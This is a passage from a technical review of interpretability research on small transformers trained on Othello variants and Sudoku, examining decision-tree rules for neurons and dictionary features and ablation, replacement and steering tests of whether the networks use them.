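
### How the tree scores change with depth

To find a rule for each feature, Zhang trained a decision tree to predict whether the feature was active. The trees could use about 700 facts, including the colour and owner of every disc, the latest flips, up to six previous moves and summaries such as the total number of discs. Each tree could be up to ten splits deep, compared with four for the trees that Singh and colleagues fitted to neurons. The table shows the average number of active features and the share whose tree passed each F1 threshold. The shares for F1 above 0.90 are calculated from the counts in the thesis.

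| Layer | Transcoder: active | F1 > 0.99 | F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder: active | F1 > 0.99 | F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 29.7 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 10.3 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 45.4 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 37.4 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 19.2 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 24.0 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 29.9 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 22.9 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 227.9 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 256.1 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

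Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple features and later layers hold complex ones. The shares at the 0.99 threshold fit this, falling with each layer. But at 0.90, the transcoders' share falls until layer 3 and then rises, while the autoencoders' share is highest in the middle layers. The two thresholds differ partly because many late features need long rules. Zhang notes that most of the layer 5 transcoder features above 0.90 have deep trees that people can't easily read.

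Errors in the network's representation of the board are another likely reason why such a small share of later features reaches 0.99. The trees predict features from the true board, but a feature can only follow the board as the network represents it. Linear probes read the board with 79.0% accuracy after layer 0 and a peak accuracy of 98.0% after layer 4. If a square is "theirs" in 30% of positions and the network's representation swaps "mine" and "theirs" there in 2% of positions, even a feature that perfectly matched that representation would have an F1 of only about 0.97.

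One layer 4 feature fits this well. Its rule is only that square 8 is "theirs", and its F1 is 0.959. Layer 0's near-perfect features mostly concern easier facts, such as what the latest move was or whether anyone has played on a certain square, which the network can read directly from the move list. Trees that used the probe's readings instead of the true board would show how much of the decline comes from errors in the network's board. Using the probe's readings made little difference to the neuron trees of Singh and colleagues, but their network is more accurate and their threshold was lower.

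Zhang trained the trees on equal numbers of positions with the feature on and off. If the test positions were balanced too, F1 would overstate how well the rules work in real games. Suppose a feature is on in 1% of positions, and its rule applies to 99% of those positions and 1% of the others. The rule's F1 is 0.99 in a balanced sample. In real games, the feature is off in half of the positions where the rule applies, and F1 is 0.66.

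Duplicates also count separately. One transcoder feature in layer 2 detects an almost full board, with an F1 of 0.993, and has 29 copies. If the copies score equally well, 30 of the layer's 67 features with an F1 above 0.99 detect the same thing.

### Missing facts or weak trees

When a tree fails, either the method is too weak or the list lacks the right facts. To find out which, Zhang also used the same facts to train random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees. This time the threshold was 0.90.

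| Which methods exceed 0.90 | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

In the few remaining cases, only the single tree passed, usually because the forest had fitted the training examples too closely. Zhang concludes that missing facts are a bigger obstacle than weak trees. But for the transcoders the two groups are about the same size, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from the autoencoders.

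These figures also conflict with the earlier ones. Single trees exceed 0.90 for 49.8% of all autoencoder features in the layer-by-layer counts, but trees and forests both exceed it for 70.3% in the comparison with forests. The thesis doesn't explain the difference, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Even if the shares are right, a forest's failure doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the list. The list already includes every square of the board, but both trees and forests would have difficulty fitting a feature that depends on a weighted sum of many squares. A method that can handle such sums, such as a small neural network trained on the same facts, would be a better test.

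The list of facts seems to include the number of legal moves and where they tend to lie, but not whether each particular square is legal. That omission could leave some late-layer features unexplained. In the Fudan group's network, the last MLP's features mostly represented whether particular squares were legal. On a 6×6 board, 12 patterns of discs can make a corner move legal, four in each of three directions, so a tree would struggle to work out the corner's legality from individual discs. Adding one fact for each playable square would show how many of the unexplained features represent legal moves.

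### Rules early or rules late

Singh and colleagues found that the neurons with the clearest rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6 of Li and colleagues' network. In Zhang's dictionaries, the share of features with an F1 above 0.99 is highest in layer 0 and lowest in layer 5. Layer 5 has the largest number of such autoencoder features, 280, but they are a small part of more than 4,000.

Layer 5 is the last layer in Zhang's network but the third from last in Li and colleagues', where the closest match is layer 7. Singh and colleagues left layer 7 out of one of their experiments because simple rules don't explain it well. They thought it mainly cleans up the final output. Both studies found the last layer hard to describe. Zhang's last layer also has the densest dictionaries, with 228 and 256 active features for a vector of only 128 numbers. That is hardly sparse, so we shouldn't expect each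 feature to have a simple meaning.

The thresholds explain more of the difference. Singh and colleagues counted neurons with scores above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, which a neuron can reach by approximating a board pattern fairly well. Features for directly readable facts are the most likely to pass a threshold of 0.99, and these seem to make up the largest share in layer 0.

The unit of analysis probably matters most in the early layers. If a layer 0 neuron responds to several unrelated moves, its tree will do badly, but a dictionary can split it into features that each respond to one move. Splitting helps much less with a late neuron that already detects a single board pattern. Both studies could therefore be right about their own units if early layers spread simple facts across neurons and later layers concentrate board patterns in single neurons. No study has yet applied both methods to the same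 network.

### Comparing F1 with R²

To argue that superposition limits the accuracy of the neuron trees, Zhang compares two different scores, an R² of about 0.8 for neurons and an F1 above 0.99 for dictionary features. F1 measures only whether a rule predicts when a feature is on, while R² also measures how well it predicts activation strength.

Consider a feature that is off in half of all positions and has a strength of 1 in a quarter and 9 in the other quarter. A rule that always predicts correctly whether it is on has an F1 of 1. The best single prediction for the "on" positions is their average, 5, which gives an average squared error of 8 over all positions. The variance is 14.25, so

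R² = 1 − 8 / 14.25 ≈ 0.44.

The same rule scores perfectly on one measure but would miss the 0.7 threshold on the other. Real features also vary in strength. One of Zhang's layer 0 features has an F1 of 1.000, but its activation ranges from 5.6 to 10.4 while it is on in a single game. A layer 1 feature for the end of the game rises from 0.9 to 11.0 within a few moves.

A comparison with the F1 scores of Singh and colleagues' on/off trees would have been fairer. Even then, the definition of "on" would differ, because JumpReLU sets inactive features to exactly zero, while GELU neurons have no such cutoff. Zhang's trees could also draw on more than twice as many facts and use more splits. Some of the apparent advantage of dictionary features could therefore come from the larger trees and the more lenient score.

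## What happens when parts are removed or replaced

A rule can predict a neuron or a dictionary feature almost perfectly even if the network hardly uses that unit. To find out whether a unit matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the predictions. Most such tests on Othello networks show that the units matter, although a test of one set of rules for flipping discs failed. Even when the units matter, changing them often has only a small effect on the predicted moves.

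### Needed or sufficient

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) distinguishes between removing a part, which tests whether it is necessary, and putting its saved activations back, which tests whether it is sufficient to produce an effect. Researchers can also replace a unit with the output of a rule to test whether the rule describes the unit well enough, or swap two features to test whether the network uses them as their labels suggest.

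Suppose a neuron seems to detect one board pattern for C0. If the network depends on the neuron, removing it should lower C0's probability when the pattern is present. If the rule describing the neuron is accurate, replacing the neuron's activation with the rule's output should change little. If the label is right, switching the neuron on when the pattern is absent should raise C0's probability. A replacement test means little without a removal test, because replacing an unimportant neuron has little effect whatever the replacement.

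Backup components make the effects of removal harder to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer's effect increased to compensate, even though the model had been trained without dropout.

Removing several parts at once can reveal backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified three main heads for a task and eight backups. The study ranked the other 141 heads by how much they mattered. When it removed heads one at a time from the intact network, a backup ranked above a non-backup 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When it measured how much more each head mattered once the main heads were gone, the figure rose to 94%.

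Some apparent backups may not be responding to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe many of them as counterweights that already oppose a signal in the intact network. Their formula for a later unit's contribution is

contribution = own + γλ,

where λ measures the earlier signal. It is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A counterweight has a negative γ. Suppose a layer 5 neuron adds 4 to a move's score, and a layer 7 neuron subtracts 1.5 in response. Removing the layer 5 neuron takes away the 4 but also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.5.

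Of the 81 units that Ahmad and colleagues tested in four language models, 68 followed this formula, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose the units for their connection to words for true and false, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. The formula also shows why the type of ablation matters. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can leave a different amount of signal in each position. Zero is a normal value for a pattern neuron that is usually off, where it means "pattern absent", but it may never occur in a clock neuron that is always on.

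### Removing neurons that detect legal moves

The 2024 neuron survey removed each of its pattern neurons in turn, using games that contained at least one of that neuron's patterns. Removing a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of the other squares by an average of 0.03%.

These figures must be percentage points. Probabilities add up to 100%, so a loss of 1.5 points on one square, spread over the 59 others, adds about 0.025 points to each, close to the reported 0.03. With seven legal moves, each has a probability of about 14%, so removing one neuron takes away roughly a tenth of its move's probability.

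An effect this small means that the network rarely depends on a single pattern neuron. The neurons may still be important, because several patterns can make the same move legal, several neurons can detect the same pattern, and counterweights in layer 7 may make up for part of the loss.

Removing a pattern neuron in layer 7 raised the probability of that neuron's move by an average of 15 percentage points, which would take a move from 14% to about 29%. These neurons therefore suppress legal moves, as their output weights suggest.

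The survey's explanation is that these layer 7 neurons keep strongly supported moves from getting more than an equal share of the probability. A small three-layer network for the 6×6 board has similar features in its last MLP. Each is active when a certain move is legal and lowers that move's score, except when the network predicts the final move of the game. The exception fits the explanation, since a single legal move doesn't have to share probability with others. A more direct test would check whether removing a layer 7 neuron has a larger effect when more patterns support the move.

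### Replacing neurons with their trees

To test their decision trees, Singh and colleagues took the neurons whose trees had an R² above 0.7 and replaced each activation with the tree's prediction, leaving all other neurons unchanged. They did this for the first few layers, then for the last few, adding one layer at a time and leaving out layer 7.

When trees replaced the neurons, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. When Singh and colleagues removed the same neurons or set them to their average values, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The network's predictions therefore depend on these neurons, and the trees preserve most of the information that the rest of the network uses from them.

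The evidence is stronger for the later layers. Because the trees use the true board, a tree in an early layer can supply correct information that the network hasn't computed yet, which could hide errors in the tree's rule. By layer 5, the network's representation of the board is nearly perfect, so the trees add little information. Repeating the replacement test with the trees that use the probe's readings would avoid this problem.

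The test also doesn't show that rules can replace the whole network. The neurons without good trees, more than half of those in layer 5, kept their real activations and may have corrected some of the trees' mistakes.

### Removing the neurons for one pattern

In a more targeted test, Singh and colleagues removed all the neurons that their trees matched to one pattern, which should get around some of the backups. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the centre to make the comparison fair, and one was randomly assigned as the target and the other as the control.

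They then set the target's neurons to zero in two groups of positions from 500 games. In one group, only the target pattern was present, and in the other, only the control. If the neurons detect the target pattern specifically, removing them should do much more harm in the first group.

| Effect on the legal move | All squares: target | All squares: control | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control |
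|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% of original probability | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The outer squares are those outside the central 4×4 block. Singh and colleagues reported them separately because the test worked poorly on the 12 playable squares inside that block, where the computation seems to be more spread out across neurons.

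The target results are worse than the control results on every measure, so the neurons contribute to the patterns their trees describe. But the gap depends heavily on the measure. It is about tenfold for outer squares that fall below 1% of their original probability, and less than twofold for the average fall in probability across all squares.

The absolute effects are modest. With the target's neurons removed, the move keeps more than 1% of its original probability in 94.2% of cases and more than 10% in 71.3%. Singh and colleagues also measured how often the top N predictions were all legal, where N is the number of legal moves. This rate fell from almost 100% to 99.4% for the targets and to 99.7% for the controls.

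One example shows why this accuracy hardly changes. Removing the neurons lowered the score for D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. If the other legal moves kept their scores, D1's probability relative to each of them would fall by a factor of about 90. But illegal moves scored about 2.19, so D1 still ranked above them and the prediction counted as correct. In another case, D1 fell to 1.61, below some illegal moves, and the prediction counted as wrong.

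Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must also help to predict these moves. The fall in the control group also suggests this, since many of the removed neurons probably support the square through more than one pattern. The test covers only one target pattern per square, or 60 of the 960 possible patterns, and each of those 60 has a single opposing disc. Longer patterns would be a harder test for trees limited to four questions.

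The reported averages of 7.7% for the 48 outer squares and 5.8% for all 60 squares are slightly inconsistent, because the overall average would be 6.2% even if the other 12 squares were at zero. The 5.8% could still be right if squares with more test positions count for more, or if the two averages come from separate runs with different random choices of target.

### The flipping rules

The thesis project that proposed the Previous Color Circuit also tested whether individual neurons flip discs. Each of its rules specifies a closing disc, a direction and a number of captured discs. For example, one rule describes the capture of a single disc on the diagonal that ends at C2.

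A neuron was matched to a rule if its average activation was more than 0.17 higher when the rule held than when it didn't. This threshold comes from the GELU curve, whose lowest value is about −0.17. The average without the rule can't be below that, so an average more than 0.17 higher must be positive. The neuron could still be active most of the time, though, since averages of 1.0 with the rule and 0.8 without it would pass.

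For each move, the experiment kept the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and set all the others to their averages. A probe then read which discs counted as flipped after the layer. The comparison covered only squares whose reading had changed during that layer in the normal run, and tested whether the reduced network gave the same reading.

If the assigned neurons did the flipping, keeping only them should have worked much better than setting every neuron to its average. It did so only in later layers, where so many neurons met the loose threshold for being assigned to a rule that much of the MLP remained.

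The author had expected the test to succeed and later listed several doubts about it. The code may have contained a bug, since the author had thoroughly checked only one example, the flip caused by L1N1411. The neuron assignments also needed more checking before such a large experiment. The author suggested next repeating the test on a single square or rule and looking at the cases where it fails.

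Even without a bug, the failure could have several explanations. The test included readings that changed from "flipped" to "not flipped" as well as the reverse, but the rules only describe captures. Neurons that cancel a mistaken flip would not match any rule, so the test would remove them. It would also remove neurons like L0N377, which matter because they keep other neurons off. And a real flip may need the combined output of many approximate rules, none of which matches an exact capture well.

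This result is consistent with the successful tree replacements, because the flipping test was much stricter and used cruder rules. It removed everything outside those rules, whereas Singh and colleagues kept the neurons that their rules couldn't explain.

### Going around the middle layers

The same project found that the last MLP needs surprisingly little from the middle layers' direct output. Normally, this MLP receives everything that earlier layers have added to the stream at the current position. The author replaced that input with

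stream after layer 0 + output of layer 7's heads,

which leaves out everything that layers 1 to 6 wrote at that position, except what layer 7's heads pass on. In 1,024 games, the share of positions where the top move was illegal rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%.

With 59 predictions per game, that is an increase from about four errors to 37. The change is larger on F1, a stricter measure that compares all the predicted moves with the legal ones. F1 fell from 0.993 to 0.961, so the network missed legal moves or included illegal ones more often, even though its top choice was nearly always legal.

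Error rates are hard to compare across studies. Garg found an error rate for Li and colleagues' unmodified network that is about as high as the thesis project's rate after the change. The two studies may have treated passes or the ends of games differently. The rise from four errors to 37 is better evidence because both figures come from the same games.

The middle layers may still be necessary despite this result, because layer 7's heads still read the complete stream, including the output of layers 1 to 6. Some of these heads read the current position, so they can copy information about the board or the legal moves from there and pass it to the MLP. Together, the eight heads can carry 8 × 64 = 512 numbers, as many as the stream holds.

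The author also tried removing layers 3 to 5 at early positions and layers 1 and 2 at late ones, but the network did not perform nearly as well.

### Changing features in one game

Zhang tested individual dictionary features in the six-layer network for the 6×6 board. Swapping two move detectors in layer 0, as described earlier, raised the probability of one move from 0.05% to 14.1%, though that move was legal only if the false move had been played. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance after removing a feature, because the swap made a specific move more likely, in line with the false information.

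Zhang also edited the board in layer 4. At one point in the game, the opponent held square 8, and nine transcoder features had rules that involved this square. Zhang set all nine to zero, then compared moves that were legal only on the real board with one that would be legal only if the opponent did not hold square 8.

| Edit | Legal only on the real board: squares 2 and 3 | Legal only on the altered board: square 6 |
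|---|---|---|
| None | 25.68% | 0.02% |
| Nine features set to zero | 21.84% | 7.37% |
| Three features set to zero | 17.48% | 5.55% |
| One unrelated feature set to zero | 26.01% | 0.02% |

The rise for square 6 is large and specific, since the unrelated feature had no such effect. But the edit only partly changed the board that the network used. If the board had changed fully, squares 2 and 3 would have been illegal and their probability should have fallen close to zero, but they kept most of it. Removing only three of the features lowered their probability further than removing all nine, so some of the other six may have been reducing it.

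The same kind of edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect on square 6. Zhang suggests that other features may have carried the same information, or that later layers may have restored it. The edit's success in layer 4 therefore doesn't show that the board first becomes important there.

A layer 0 feature for "nobody has played on 19" shows how such information builds up over several positions. Removing it at the third move alone roughly halved the probability of playing on 19. When Zhang removed it at every position up to the current move, the probability fell from 40.5% to 8.5% at the third move and was below 0.11% from the ninth move to the thirteenth. The later predictions must therefore have relied partly on copies of the feature at earlier positions.

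Removing one layer 1 feature improved the network's predictions. After the third move, the network gave a 19.6% probability to square 7, which already held a disc. Setting the feature to zero reduced this to 6.2% and raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. The feature made the prediction worse even though a rule combining past moves, the board and recent flips describes it almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.991.

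Removing sparse autoencoder features had similar effects. In layer 2, removing the feature for "nobody has played on 16" cut the probability of playing there by more than 90% at all 14 points where the move was legal. In layer 4, removing ten features for the opponent's disc on square 20 raised the probability of moves that are legal only without that disc from 20.0% to 34.1%. A control edit raised it only to 20.4%.

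All these tests come from a single 32-move game, and Zhang presents them as case studies. They show that the network can use these features as their labels suggest, but not how often it does. Testing randomly chosen features and positions would give a better estimate.

### Removing the board directions

Singh and colleagues removed directions rather than components, two for each square. New probes, trained on 50,000 games and tested on 10,000 others, then scored 33% instead of 99.4%, so the test found no second linear copy of the board.

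The fall is striking because the test removes only two of the stream's 512 dimensions. But 33% seems too low for an ordinary accuracy score. Averaged over a game, almost half of the squares are empty, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would score about 47%. The 33% may be an average that gives each label equal weight, or the new probe may have trained badly. The drop is still good evidence against a second copy that a linear probe could read, but it doesn't rule out one that only a nonlinear probe could read.

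The result is compatible with backup neurons, because removing a direction erases what every neuron wrote along it. But the test measured only what a probe could read, not the effect on the predicted moves.

Other directions have not yet been tested to see whether the network uses them. At layer 5, linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and their directions for the two are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83. *From States to Dynamics* leaves for future work the question of whether pushing the activations towards an illegal move would change the network's behaviour.

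### Two sets of rules in one network

The tests so far looked for the parts behind one set of rules. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on two games whose rules sometimes conflict, then looked for the parts that decide which rules apply. In their variant NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line:

```
Before Black moves    B W W W .
After, in Othello     B B B B B
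After, in NoMidFlip   B B W B B
```

The two games produce the same board as long as every captured line has at most two discs. After a longer capture the boards differ, but the same list of moves can remain legal in both games for a while. The network then has to estimate which game the moves come from and predict moves from both.

A probe can read the network's estimate of which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues set parts of the network to zero and measured how much this lowered the probe's margin in favour of the right game in layer 4 (layer 5 in their numbering). Removing the layer 3 MLP lowered the margin most, by 3.97. Removing all of layer 4's heads lowered it by 1.58, and removing layer 4's MLP lowered it by 1.16.

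One layer 4 head caused most of the attention effect. Removing it alone lowered the margin by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head. Removing all eight heads together lowered the margin by less than removing this one, so some of the others may slightly counteract its effect.

To remove a single attention head, researchers need to change its output before the matrix O combines it with the outputs of the other heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes code that instead set a head-sized slice of the layer's final output to zero. O has already mixed the heads by that point, so this removes part of every head's contribution.

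The layer 3 MLP mainly adds information about squares whose states differ between the two games. Its average output along the directions separating the two possible states was 2.16 for those squares and close to zero for the rest. The layer 4 head then passes this information on, and the layer 4 MLP continues the process.

To test whether this path controls the choice of game, Chawla and colleagues pushed its activations towards one game or the other. They used move sequences that were legal in both games and considered only next moves that were legal in just one. The share of probability on Othello's moves rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they pushed towards Othello, and fell from 0.48 to 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. Pushing the activations of the second most important layer 4 head in the same way did not change the share.

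Removing the path barely affected the usual measure of success, the total probability on legal moves, which fell from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A test based only on legal moves would have missed most of what this path does, because the two games usually agree on which moves are legal.

The increase for the wrong game accounts for only about a third of the lost probability. The rest must have gone to moves that were legal in neither game, so removing the path also does some general damage.

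The network can handle different conflicts in different places. In another variant, DelFlank, players can place discs next to their own, and captured discs disappear from the board. Its games soon diverge from Othello, and of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello games at move 10. In a network trained on Othello and DelFlank, pushing the activations in layers 1 and 2 changed which rules it followed, but pushing those in layer 4 had almost no effect. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so the exact layers might differ in another run.

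### A Sudoku rule from start to finish

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) obtained a much clearer result for one rule of Sudoku. They trained an eight-layer transformer on records of solved puzzles, and it filled in 98.4% of the cells correctly. The rule concerns naked singles, empty cells where the digits already in the row, column and box leave only one possibility.

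The middle layers first rule out digits. Some heads read a particular group of rows or columns, or a single box, and lower the scores for digits that are already there. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages, one head at a time. Scores for forbidden digits rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own area and fell slightly in a comparison area.

Before the last MLP, the correct digit for a naked single already ranks first among the nine digits for its cell in 98.77% of cases. The last MLP then determines which cell to fill. It has 91 neurons that detect naked singles, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten. When a cell's neuron activates, it raises the scores of all nine digits there by nearly the same amount. Since the correct digit already had the highest score in its cell, it now also scores higher than the digits for other cells.

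For example, suppose the correct digit for a cell scores 6, the next-highest digit for the same cell scores 2, and a digit for another cell scores 8. If the neuron adds 11 to every digit in its cell, the scores become 17, 13 and 8, so the neuron can select the cell without any information about which digit is correct.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow used 1,000 positions with two naked singles. In each position, they took the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill and set them to their average values. The correct digit's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The other naked single's score rose by only 0.66, so the neurons are specific to their own cells.

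The output weights alone give an increase of about 3.0 for each digit. This figure is probably per unit of activation. If so, an activation of about 3.8 would account for the fall of 11.4, which is plausible because the researchers selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher when their cell was a naked single.

The effect is far larger than the 1.5-point loss from removing a typical Othello pattern neuron. One likely reason is that most Sudoku cells have only one such neuron, while several patterns and neurons can support an Othello move. Kniazev and Fijalkow also trained their network without dropout. Because these neurons are in the last MLP, no later layer can make up for their loss.

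The explanation covers the steps from ruling out digits to choosing a cell, but not how the heads come to read the right rows, columns and boxes. It also covers only naked singles. The network needs other methods when a digit has just one possible place in a row, column or box, or when it has to guess and go back.
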